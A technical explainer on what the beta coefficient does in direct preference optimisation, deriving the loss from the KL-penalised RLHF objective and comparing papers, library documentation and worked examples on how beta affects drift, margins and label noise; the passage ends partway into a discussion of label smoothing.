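# What the beta coefficient controls in direct preference optimisation

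## The DPO objective and the two readings of its coefficient

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, one of which a human or machine annotator has marked as better. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the model as the baseline. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, presented it as a way to pursue the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) without reinforcement learning. Developers adopted it quickly. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, counts Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it. The loss contains one coefficient, beta, whose value the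 developer has to choose.

Researchers disagree about the effect of increasing beta. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026), a variant of DPO that reweights the tokens of the rejected response, treats beta as the strength of a regulariser, so larger values hold the trained model closer to the reference model and smaller values permit larger deviations. *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a variant with a separate beta for each pair, describes the opposite effect, with larger values enforcing stronger updates and smaller ones giving softer updates and "tighter anchoring to the reference distribution". *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) leans towards the second reading. It treats beta as the strength of the preference signal, so a small beta weakens the signal and a large one risks overly aggressive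 updates.

The same argument appears in the comments on a DPO tutorial by Wolfe, who writes a machine learning newsletter. A reader quoted the tutorial's claim that a higher beta means more aggressive updates and asked whether it should be the other way round, since the same sentence describes beta as the weight on a constraint. The derivation of the loss shows why the reader and Wolfe both had a point.

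### Preferences, rewards and a price on drift

Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$. Seen as such a distribution, the model is a policy, $\pi(y\mid x)$. DPO involves two policies: the one in training, and the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which stays fixed and is usually the model from which training starts. The standard measure of how far the first has moved from the second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

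$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

"Drift" here means the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference, averaged over prompts and over responses sampled from the trained policy. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the trained policy puts weight on responses that are improbable under the reference. Because the responses are sampled from the trained policy, a response in the training data that this policy would almost never write contributes almost nothing.

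Preferences enter through a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of an annotator preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The probability could equally be written as $\sigma\big((r_1-r_2)/s\big)$, where the preference-noise scale $s$ is how large a reward difference must be before annotators choose consistently. A large $s$ means noisy labels. The standard Bradley–Terry model fixes $s$ at one, which is a convention about the units of reward.

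RLHF uses this model in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood. They then train the policy, by reinforcement learning, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

averaged over prompts, where $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}$ means the average over the policy's own responses. Here $\lambda$ (lambda) is a price: one unit of drift costs $\lambda$ units of reward. Rafailov and colleagues explain why anyone would want to charge it. A reward model is accurate only around the kind of text it has learned from, and without a penalty the policy may wander away from that text, or collapse onto a single high-reward answer and lose its variety. In practice the training code samples responses from the current policy, subtracts $\lambda\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward of each, and maximises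 what is left, commonly with an algorithm named PPO. So RLHF code works with an actual estimate of drift, on fresh samples, throughout training.

Rafailov and colleagues use the letter beta for both the KL penalty weight $\lambda$ and the coefficient in their own loss, and Lambert follows them. This probably causes much of the confusion about beta, and using separate letters makes the derivation much easier to follow.

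### From a penalty to a coefficient inside a sigmoid

Take a single prompt. The RLHF objective is the average, over the policy's responses, of $r-\lambda\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\lambda$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\lambda}r(x,y)\right]$$

Now define a new distribution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\lambda}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)$$

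where the constant $Z(x)$ is there to make the probabilities sum to one. With this definition the expression to minimise becomes $\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$ at all. The first is never negative and reaches zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ coincide, a fact known as Gibbs' inequality. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$ itself, exactly, provided that the policy is free to take any shape.

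This solution is an exponential tilt of the reference. It multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(r/\lambda)$ and then rescales. The tilt grows quickly as $\lambda$ shrinks. Suppose that two responses are equally likely under the reference and differ by 1 in reward. The odds in favour of the better one are about 2.7 to 1 with $\lambda=1$ and about 22,000 to 1 with $\lambda=0.1$.

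Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a real language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by reading the equation backwards, with the reward as the unknown. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\lambda\log Z(x)$$

The awkward constant is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry needs nothing except the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. Writing $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, what remains is $\lambda$ times a quantity that deserves its own name. For any policy $\pi$, the margin is

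$$\Delta=G(\pi)-G(\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad G(\pi)=\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$$

that is, the log-probability gap between the two responses under the policy, minus the same gap under the reference. For the optimal policy, the reward difference equals $\lambda\Delta$. Put that into Bradley–Terry, with the noise scale left visible, and the probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$ is

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{s}\,\Delta\right)=\sigma(\beta\Delta)$$

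This step divides lambda, the multiplier on the drift penalty, by $s$ to give beta, the multiplier inside the sigmoid. When $s$ is fixed at one, the two are equal, so the same letter can be used for both. If the annotators are noisier than that, $s$ is larger, and the same lambda gives a smaller beta.

What is left is ordinary statistics. Replace the unknown optimum by the policy in training, and choose its parameters to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible:

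$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)\right]$$

where the average runs over the preference pairs. The product $u=\beta\Delta$ is the scaled margin, and the loss of a pair depends on $u$ and on nothing else. Some numbers help. Say the policy gives the preferred response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −45, while the reference gives −42 and −44. The gaps are 5 and 2, so $\Delta=3$. At a beta of 0.1 the scaled margin is 0.3, the implied preference probability is 57% and the loss is 0.55. At a beta of 0.5 the same policy, on the same pair, has a scaled margin of 1.5, an implied probability of 82% and a loss of 0.20. (At the start of training, when policy and reference are identical, $\Delta$ is zero and the loss is $\log 2\approx0.69$ whatever beta is.)

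This loss has no KL term. The code that Lambert reproduces takes four log-probabilities per pair, subtracts them to get $\Delta$, multiplies by beta and applies a log-sigmoid. It doesn't sample from the policy or estimate its drift from the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as "implicitly integrated" through the reference model. That is fair, but the constraint then depends on the assumption that the policy which minimises the loss also solves a KL-penalised problem with beta as the penalty coefficient.

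Because the coefficient's position has changed, raising it has a different effect. The RLHF objective has two terms, and raising lambda strengthens the pull towards the reference but leaves the reward term unchanged. The DPO loss has only one term, so raising beta changes the whole loss instead of reweighting one term against another.

### Beta in software documentation

Most people who set beta will have seen it in a configuration file with a one-line explanation. These explanations are not much more consistent than those in the papers.

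The first reading appears in the appendix to Rafailov and colleagues' paper, where a code comment describes beta as a "temperature controlling strength of KL penalty", although the code below it contains no KL penalty. In an experiment on steering the sentiment of film reviews, they varied beta (0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5) to set how conservative the policy should be, which fits the comment.

Later documentation kept the term "temperature". PyTorch's torchtune page *DPOLoss* describes beta as a temperature parameter, typically between 0.1 and 0.5. Microsoft's guide to DPO on Azure and an older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* use the same word and range. The term is confusing because a temperature is normally a divisor. In the exponential tilt, $\lambda$ divides the reward, and a lower temperature makes the policy more extreme. In the loss, beta multiplies the margin, so it acts as an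 inverse temperature, and a higher value makes the sigmoid steeper. He and colleagues are describing the sigmoid when they write, correctly, that a larger beta sharpens the decision boundary.

Other companies describe beta in terms of constraint. Anyscale's *Preference Tuning With DPO* presents it as the "amount of regularization", usually between 0 and 1, with higher values keeping the output distribution closer to the reference; its example configuration uses 0.01. OpenAI's *Direct Preference Optimization*, the guide for a fine-tuning service that the company is winding down, allows values from 0 to 2 and describes high ones as conservative and low ones as aggressive. OpenAI's *Class FineTuningJob.Method.Dpo.Hyperparameters.Beta*, a page of its Java library reference, states that a higher beta increases the weight of the penalty between policy and reference, which, read literally, describes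 lambda.

Some developers give both readings at once. In Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the current documentation of the widely used TRL library, the explanation of the loss describes beta as controlling "the strength of the preference signal", while the parameter list says a higher beta means less deviation from the reference model. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* gives both readings in one line, where beta controls preference strength and higher values are more conservative. EasyDeL, another training library, describes beta as controlling deviation from the reference, with higher values making training "focus more on preference matching". A newcomer can't tell from EasyDeL's description whether to raise or lower beta to keep a model close to where it started.

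There is much more agreement on values. The default is 0.1 in TRL, torchtune and EasyDeL, Thinking Machines recommends starting there, and Dutulescu and colleagues describe values around 0.1 as common practice. Rafailov and colleagues also used 0.1, except on a summarisation task, where they used 0.5. This agreement is only limited evidence that 0.1 is a good choice, because Rafailov and colleagues say they did not meaningfully tune beta in the summarisation experiments, and some of the defaults were probably copied from others (torchtune's implementation, according to its page, is based on TRL's). A value of 0.1 may also mean something entirely different under another loss. TRL uses the same beta setting for many alternatives to the standard DPO loss, and with the hinge loss, for instance, beta is the reciprocal of a target margin.

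### The constraint reading and the scale reading

Anyscale and the older TRL documentation also share the claim that training ignores the reference model as beta tends to zero. This is correct for the exact optimum. As beta falls, the tilt towards high-reward responses grows without limit, and in the limit the policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response, however improbable that response was under the reference, provided it was possible at all. But the gradient of the loss also fades to zero as beta does, so the training signal that should move the model to that optimum disappears. When beta is zero, every pair has a scaled margin of zero and a loss of $\log 2$ under every policy, so a model that starts at the reference stays there.

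The constraint reading describes the objective's optimum. Beta sets how strongly the policy is held to the reference, so a smaller beta means more drift. The best argument for this reading is that the derivation is exact. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, for any positive beta and any reference that gives every response some probability, every reward function can be expressed by some policy, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt and changes no preference. Beta therefore determines how far the policy must move to fit a set of preferences, not which preferences it can fit. If annotators prefer one response to another 73% of the time, the fitted margin multiplied by beta is 1, so the margin itself must be 10 at a beta of 0.1 and 20 at a beta of 0.05. Lambert states this reading strongly, writing that in DPO the KL distance is "set explicitly" by beta and that training steps towards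 the solution beta defines. "Explicitly" slightly overstates the case even in theory, because beta sets the penalty on drift and the amount of drift also depends on the rewards, though the direction of the effect is clear enough.

The scale reading starts from the training run. Nobody jumps to the optimum; a run begins at the reference and takes a limited number of steps. The gradient of the loss on one pair is

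$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\nabla_\theta\Delta$$

and He and colleagues label its first two factors "scale" and "saturation". At the first step every margin is zero, so the second factor is one half for every pair, whatever beta is. Halve beta and the first gradient keeps its direction and has half the length. Under plain gradient descent with an unchanged learning rate, the model then moves half as far. As margins grow the second factor shrinks, and for the same margin it is smaller under a large beta, which complicates the picture later in the run. Still, on this view beta is mainly a scale on the preference signal and on the updates, and it limits drift only indirectly, through how far a run of a given length happens to get. The prediction for a short run is the reverse of the other one: lower beta, smaller updates, less drift.

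Feng and Yang's description matches this, but the loss printed in their paper omits the reference policy and applies beta to the plain log-probability gap between the two responses. In that formula, beta can only be read as a scale, because there is no reference policy for it to keep the trained model close to.

He and colleagues use both readings in one paper. They introduce beta as the control on a trade-off between fitting the labels and staying close to the reference, derive it from the KL-penalised objective, and then describe its practical effect in the opposite direction. This is less of a mistake than it seems, because one reading concerns where the minimum of the loss lies and the other concerns how quickly a run moves towards it. But the claim that a small beta gives "tighter anchoring" is about drift, and it is false at the exact optimum and can hold only for runs that stop before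 reaching it. How far short real runs stop, and how the optimiser uses the gradient's length, are empirical questions that the derivation does not settle.

The configuration file's description of beta, "higher means closer to the reference", is little help in choosing a value, because it describes the end point of training and need not hold for a run that is far from that point. The training metric that Hugging Face names "rewards/margins" is also easy to misread, because it is the average of the scaled margin $u$, which has already been multiplied by beta. A logged value of 1 corresponds to an average margin of 10 when beta is 0.1 but only 2 when beta is 0.5, so it helps to divide the curve by beta before interpreting it.

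## What beta determines when the loss can be minimised exactly

The constraint reading is about where training ends, so the fairest test of it is a case where training reaches the exact minimum of the loss. This requires three assumptions. The developer knows the true probability that annotators choose one response over another, whereas real data usually record a single choice. The training pairs have full coverage, meaning that they include every response the policy may produce. The policy can represent any probability distribution over responses. No real run meets these conditions, but when they hold, the effect of beta can be derived algebraically.

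### The optimal margin

Take one prompt and two responses, and call the one that most annotators choose the better response. If they choose it with probability $p$, a fraction $p$ of the labels favours a higher margin and the remaining $1-p$ favours a lower one. The expected loss for the pair is

$$-p\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

and its derivative with respect to the margin is $\beta\,[\sigma(\beta\Delta)-p]$. This is negative while the implied preference probability is below $p$ and positive once it is above, so the loss has a single minimum, at

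$$\Delta^*=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{\text{logit}(p)}{\beta}$$

The annotators supply the numerator and the developer supplies the denominator.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, put the same result in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

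The optimal policy's odds equal the reference odds multiplied by the annotators' odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. Chen and colleagues prove this for both DPO and RLHF, where beta is the KL coefficient in RLHF.

With more than two responses, different pairs could in principle call for incompatible margins. Under Bradley–Terry they never do, because each log-odds is a difference between two rewards: if A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 2, then A leads C by 3. As long as a chain of comparisons links every response to every other, the margins leave only one possible policy, which is the exponential tilt of the reference that solves the RLHF problem. Its drift has a simple dependence on beta. Write $t=1/\beta$ and measure rewards in units where the noise scale $s$ is one. Then

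$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=t\;\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

A variance is never negative, so drift grows as beta falls unless every response the policy can produce has the same reward, in which case drift does not change. This proves the constraint reading in this setting, since a larger beta gives an optimal policy closer to the reference for any reference and any set of rewards.

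### Two responses and an even reference

Suppose the reference gives each of two responses 50%, and annotators choose the better one 75% of the time, so the odds are 3 to 1 and the log-odds are about 1.10. At a beta of 1, the optimal margin is 1.10, so the policy produces the better response 75% of the time, and its drift is $0.75\log1.5+0.25\log0.5\approx0.13$. At a beta of 5, the margin shrinks to 0.22, the policy produces the better response about 55% of the time, and the drift is about 0.006. At a beta of 0.1, the margin is 11, the odds in favour of the better response are $3^{10}$, or 59,049 to 1, and the drift is just short of $\log2\approx0.69$, the maximum possible with an even two-way reference.

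When the reference model gives both responses equal probability, a beta of 1 makes the optimal policy match the annotators' split. At the common default of 0.1, the exact optimum turns a moderate majority into near certainty, so a 60% preference becomes 98%.

When beta is large, drift is roughly proportional to $1/\beta^2$, so doubling beta cuts it to about a quarter. When beta is small, drift is already near its ceiling, so lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.05 doubles the margin from 11 to 22 but hardly changes the drift. A real language model has far more than two possible responses and a much higher ceiling, so its drift would level off at smaller values of beta.

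The expected loss is 0.56 at all three settings, so the labels give no reason to choose one value of beta over another.

### Penalty and label noise in one coefficient

The derivation of the loss gave $\beta=\lambda/s$, the penalty per unit of drift divided by the preference-noise scale. So far $s$ has been one. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, model the noise as annotator bias. Every response has a fixed utility, and each annotator adds a personal bias to each utility and picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution of width $s$, the result is the Bradley–Terry model. Sun and colleagues assume a standard logistic distribution, which has a width of one. In a parallel case, a game between two players, they write the width explicitly and then remark that one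 can absorb it into the utilities.

Absorbing the noise scale $s$ into the reward doesn't affect ranking, because dividing every reward by the same positive number preserves their order. It does change the value of lambda, which is measured in units of reward. For example, a 75% preference fits a reward difference of 1.10 with a noise scale of 1 and a difference of 2.20 with a noise scale of 2 equally well. If lambda is 0.1 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, then beta, which is lambda divided by $s$, is 0.1 in both, so the DPO loss, its gradient and the optimal policy are identical.

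Kruzhilov (2026) concludes in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* that a sweep over beta changes only the ratio, so it cannot separate a change in label noise from a change in the penalty on drift. One developer who raises beta from 0.1 to 0.2 may think of this as doubling the penalty, and another as assuming annotators with half the noise. Both run the same code and get the same model, and no measurement on that model could show which of them is right. The same argument works if the noise is Gaussian instead of logistic, since the preference probability still depends only on $\lambda\Delta/s$.

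Beta can still be read as a constraint, and the same ambiguity arises when developers train a separate reward model. If they fit that model with $s$ set to one, it learns $r/s$ instead of $r$, so the KL coefficient they then choose for reinforcement learning is also $\lambda/s$. In both methods, the coefficient is the penalty per unit of drift, measured in units of label noise. At a beta of 0.1, the penalty for one unit of drift is a tenth of the reward difference at which annotators agree 73% of the time.

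When the loss is minimised exactly, cleaner labels require a larger beta to produce the same policy. Suppose a second, more careful team labels the same pairs with half the noise. Where the first team chose the better response 75% of the time, the second chooses it 90% of the time, because the log-odds double from 1.10 to 2.20. Keeping beta at 0.1 for the new labels halves lambda, the penalty on drift, and doubles the optimal margin from 11 to 22. Raising beta to 0.2 keeps lambda unchanged and the margin at 11.

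Separating lambda from $s$ requires what Kruzhilov calls "external normalization or additional information". Agreement among annotators gives only $p$, which depends on the reward difference divided by $s$, so strong agreement may mean careful annotators or easy pairs. If two teams label the same pairs and judge the same underlying rewards, the ratio of their log-odds gives the ratio of their noise scales, as in the example above. That ratio is enough for a developer to carry a lambda from one dataset to the other. Finding $s$ itself requires rewards with units defined independently of the comparisons, such as a measured success rate or a sum of money.

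A fixed normalisation can also resolve this ambiguity. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), on merging models to suit an individual user, infers a set of reward weights and a choice temperature from pairwise choices. The choices depend only on each weight divided by the temperature, so the method requires the weights to sum to one, which identifies both. For instance, fitted ratios of 6 and 2 imply a temperature of one eighth and weights of 0.75 and 0.25. This works because the rewards being weighted already have scales, whereas DPO's reward gets its scale only from the labels and the convention $s=1$.

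### A reference that ranks the pair the wrong way round

The exact optimal policy also depends on the reference, which is hard to see when the reference is even. Suppose the reference instead gives the better response 10% and the other 90%, while the annotators stay at 75%. The optimal margins are the same as before, because the margin is a change from the reference, but the resulting policies are very different.

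| Beta | Optimal margin | Policy from a 50/50 reference | Drift | Policy from a 10/90 reference | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 55/45 | 0.006 | 12/88 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 75/25 | 0.13 | 25/75 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 2.20 | 90/10 | 0.37 | 50/50 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 10.99 | 99.998/0.002 | 0.69 | 99.98/0.02 | 2.30 |

At a beta of 1 the policy still produces the worse response three times out of four. Training has tripled the odds of the better one, exactly as the annotators' 3 to 1 preference warrants, but tripling odds of 1 to 9 gives only 1 to 3. The better response becomes more likely than the worse one only when beta is below 0.5, where $3^{1/\beta}$ exceeds 9. The KL penalty is meant to limit drift from the reference, so a policy trained with a high beta keeps most of the reference's habits, including bad ones.

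Chen and colleagues used their formula to compute the ranking accuracy that existing models would have at their exact optimum, over a range of beta. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs on which a model gives the preferred response at least as much probability as the rejected one. On the validation set of AlpacaFarm, a preference dataset, the ideal accuracy of Google's Gemma 7B IT ranged from 67% to 100% depending on beta, so the choice of beta can in principle matter a great deal. For two models trained with DPO, Zephyr 7B and Tulu 2 7B, the ideal accuracy never fell below 90%, but their actual accuracy was 42%. Part of that gap arises because the ideal policy is fitted to the evaluation pairs, which the published models probably never trained on. Even so, a gap of almost 50 points suggests that these models are not at the optimum for any beta in the range.

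### The claim of conditional equivalence

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, build an objection to DPO on cases like the 10/90 reference. They state a theorem that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if every pair in the data satisfies

$$G(\pi_{\text{ref}})+\frac{r^*(x,y_w)-r^*(x,y_l)}{\beta}>0$$

where $G(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the reference's log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses, and $r^*$ is the true reward. In words, the RLHF optimum must give the preferred response the higher probability. For the 10/90 reference this is again the requirement that beta be below 0.5.

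They argue that when a pair violates the condition, DPO trains the policy to favour the preferred response more than the reference does, but may never make it more likely than the rejected one. They define an "undesirable solution space" of policies that have raised the preferred response relative to the reference but still give it less probability than the rejected one. In the example, that is every policy between 10/90 and 50/50. The DPO loss falls throughout this region, so the loss curve doesn't show that a policy is still inside it. The gradient also weakens as the policy moves towards leaving the region, which they say can trap a run there.

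The description of the region is correct and is a useful warning about loss curves, but the claim that DPO and RLHF differ there is much weaker. To prove the "only if" half, Yang and colleagues start from the RLHF optimum and show that slightly raising the preferred response's probability lowers the DPO loss. Their calculation counts only labels that favour the preferred response. With only those labels, raising its probability always lowers the loss, whether or not the pair satisfies the condition, so the result doesn't depend on the condition. The "if" half, however, assumes that labels arrive at their Bradley–Terry frequencies, with 25% favouring the other response in the example. If those frequencies apply throughout, the DPO loss is minimised at $\text{logit}(p)/\beta$ regardless of how the reference ranks the pair. Chen and colleagues' theorem gives this result with no condition on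 the reference, and a formula in Yang and colleagues' own appendix gives DPO and RLHF the same optimum.

With a beta of 1 and the 10/90 reference, both methods therefore end at 25/75. The condition marks where their shared optimum starts to match the annotators' preference. One-sided labels send DPO's optimum to infinity for every pair, because the opposite labels are missing.

Yang and colleagues also found that 45.5% of pairs failed the condition for Llama 3 8B Instruct at a beta of 0.1, on a set of UltraFeedback prompts. This implies an ideal ranking accuracy of about 55%, whereas Chen and colleagues found 90% or more for the DPO models. The models and datasets differ, but the assumed size of the rewards probably matters too. In Yang and colleagues' data the reward difference divided by beta averages 0.20, so the difference itself averages 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that is a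 preference of only 50.5%, which suggests that the rewards were on a scorer's own scale and not in units of label noise. If the typical pair were instead a 75% preference, the reward difference divided by beta would be 11, and the violation rate would fall to about 37%, assuming that the reference gaps are roughly bell-shaped. Chen and colleagues may have overestimated the reward differences, because they started from the proportion of raters who agreed, and a small panel that happens to be unanimous implies infinite odds.

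Even 37% would be a lot. The reference model's log-probability gaps have a standard deviation of 47, which is large compared with any plausible correction at a beta of 0.1. Some of that spread reflects length more than quality. A longer response has a lower total probability because more token probabilities are multiplied together, and Chen and colleagues note that preferred responses are usually longer.

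### Objectives that force the ranking

The remedy that Yang and colleagues propose is Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO). It adds to the RLHF objective a bonus, with weight $\gamma$, for the policy's average log-probability gap between preferred and rejected responses. Approximating the optimum of that problem leads them to a DPO loss with an offset:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\Delta-\gamma\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

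When $\gamma$ is zero, this is ordinary DPO. When $\gamma$ is large enough, they show, the optimum gives the preferred response the higher probability on every training pair. Taken literally, the formula gives an enormous offset for all but very short texts. Reference log-probabilities of −42 and −44, which are modest for a response of a few dozen words, give an offset above $10^{18}$ at the $\gamma$ of 0.25 that they use. That offset would be far larger than $\beta\Delta$ and would make the loss linear in the margin, with no minimum whose position beta could set. A working implementation presumably rescales these probabilities, for example by length.

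Their second proposal, E-CPOC, replaces the bonus with a requirement that the policy's gap be at least $\gamma$ on every pair. Its unsmoothed form is the same as DPO with every reference gap below $\gamma$ raised to $\gamma$. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that E-CPOC still needs experimental validation. They did test something very close to it, DPO with negative reference gaps reset to zero, and it did badly. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of a baseline, was 24%, against 34% for CPO.

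CPO itself did better than DPO in their experiments on Llama 3 8B Instruct. In the main comparison, which used an earlier judge model, CPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was slightly higher than DPO's, at 26.6% against 25.1%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder prompts, CPO won 32.6% and DPO 28.9%, and the 90% confidence intervals do not overlap. CPO's interval does overlap with that of SimPO, a method with no reference policy, which won 30.0%.

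Yang and colleagues also deliberately damaged the reference by fine-tuning the model on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, and then trained on the rest. DPO's length-corrected win rate was between 15% and 17%, and CPO's was between 24% and 28%. This is good evidence that the quality of the reference affects DPO's performance, as the exact optimum implies. But whether the condition failed barely depended on beta or the rewards in these runs. With 20% of the data corrupted, the reference gap was negative on 53.2% of pairs and the condition failed on 52.9%. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how much a lower beta would have improved DPO's results.

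When the loss can be minimised exactly, reversing a wrong ranking requires a beta below $\text{logit}(p)$ divided by the size of the reference's gap. For a 75% preference and a gap of 47, which is one standard deviation in Yang and colleagues' data, that threshold is about 0.023. The same beta applies to every other pair, so a 75% preference that the reference already ranks correctly also gets an optimal margin of 47. Fine-tuning the reference on the preferred responses first may not help. Chen and colleagues did this with several models and found no significant rise in ranking accuracy. A developer who needs particular rankings to change should check the reference's gap on those pairs before lowering beta for every pair.

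## What beta determines when each pair is labelled only once

The optimal margin, $\text{logit}(p)/\beta$, depends on the probability $p$ that annotators choose the better response. Many preference datasets contain no estimate of $p$. For example, Anthropic's public collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons has one recorded choice for each pair of responses. The observed preference for each pair is therefore 100%. Since the logit of 1 is infinite, the optimal margin is infinite at every positive beta.

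### An optimum at infinity

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, based an argument against DPO on the case where each pair has a single label. The loss on a pair is then $\log(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the margin. It is above zero at every finite margin and keeps falling as the margin grows, so no policy minimises it. The loss approaches zero as the probability of the rejected response approaches zero. It falls faster with the margin at a beta of 10 than at a beta of 0.1, but the limit is the same and does not depend on the reference policy.

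Suppose instead that ten annotators label the pair and split 9 to 1. The dissenting label adds a loss that rises without limit as the margin grows, so the total loss is lowest at a finite margin, $\Delta=\log 9/\beta\approx2.197/\beta$. This is about 22 when beta is 0.1 and 4.4 when beta is 0.5. With even one disagreement, beta sets the margin that minimises the loss, as it does at the exact optimum.

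The infinite margin need not reflect a strong preference. Azar and colleagues give the case of a true preference of 80%, for which the optimal margin at a beta of 0.1 is 13.9. With a single label, the optimum is plus infinity four times out of five and minus infinity, in favour of the worse response, the rest of the time. Even with five independent annotators, a third of such pairs would still get unanimous labels and so have an infinite optimum.

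To test the argument, Azar and colleagues trained a policy to choose among three responses, a, b and c, with one label per pair: a over b, b over c and a over c. They ran Adam, a standard optimiser, for 18,000 steps at each of several coefficients, with ten random seeds. DPO put all the probability on a every time. They also report that DPO drives a response's probability to zero if it never wins a comparison. This follows from the loss if the response loses at least one comparison. But the dataset they print for that test compares only the other two responses, once in each order, and DPO would not change the third response's probability on those labels.

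RLHF uses the same labels and in principle has the same problem, because the best-fitting reward difference for a pair with one label is also infinite. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids the problem in practice because developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits and produces finite rewards. Lambda then still sets the trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on incomplete training, which can also keep DPO's margins finite.

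### Repairs that give the margin a target

Azar and colleagues' fix is identity preference optimisation (IPO). It keeps the KL penalty but replaces the Bradley–Terry reward with a win rate, the probability that a response beats one drawn at random from the policy that generated the data. The win rate cannot exceed 1, but the Bradley–Terry reward uses a logit, which has no upper limit, so a rise in preference from 99% to 99.9% adds as much reward as a rise from 50% to 91%.

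Suppose that the data come from an even choice between two responses and that one always wins. A random opponent is the same response half the time, which counts as a tie, so the winner's win rate is 75% and the loser's is 25%. The optimal margin is the difference between them divided by the coefficient, or $1/(2\beta)$. (Azar and colleagues write the coefficient as tau.) The loss on a recorded choice measures the squared distance from that target:

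$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\left(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

At a beta of 0.1 the target is 5, and with an even reference the policy produces the preferred response 99.3% of the time. At a beta of 1 it does so 62% of the time. So beta again controls how far the optimum lies from the reference, even with one label per pair. In the test with the ordering a, b, c, the IPO optimum from an even reference assigns a probability of 96% to response a at a beta of 0.1 and 45% at a beta of 1.

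Label smoothing is a smaller change. Applied to DPO it goes by the name conservative DPO, and it assumes that each recorded label has a probability $\epsilon$ of being the wrong way round. The loss becomes

$$-(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)-\epsilon\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

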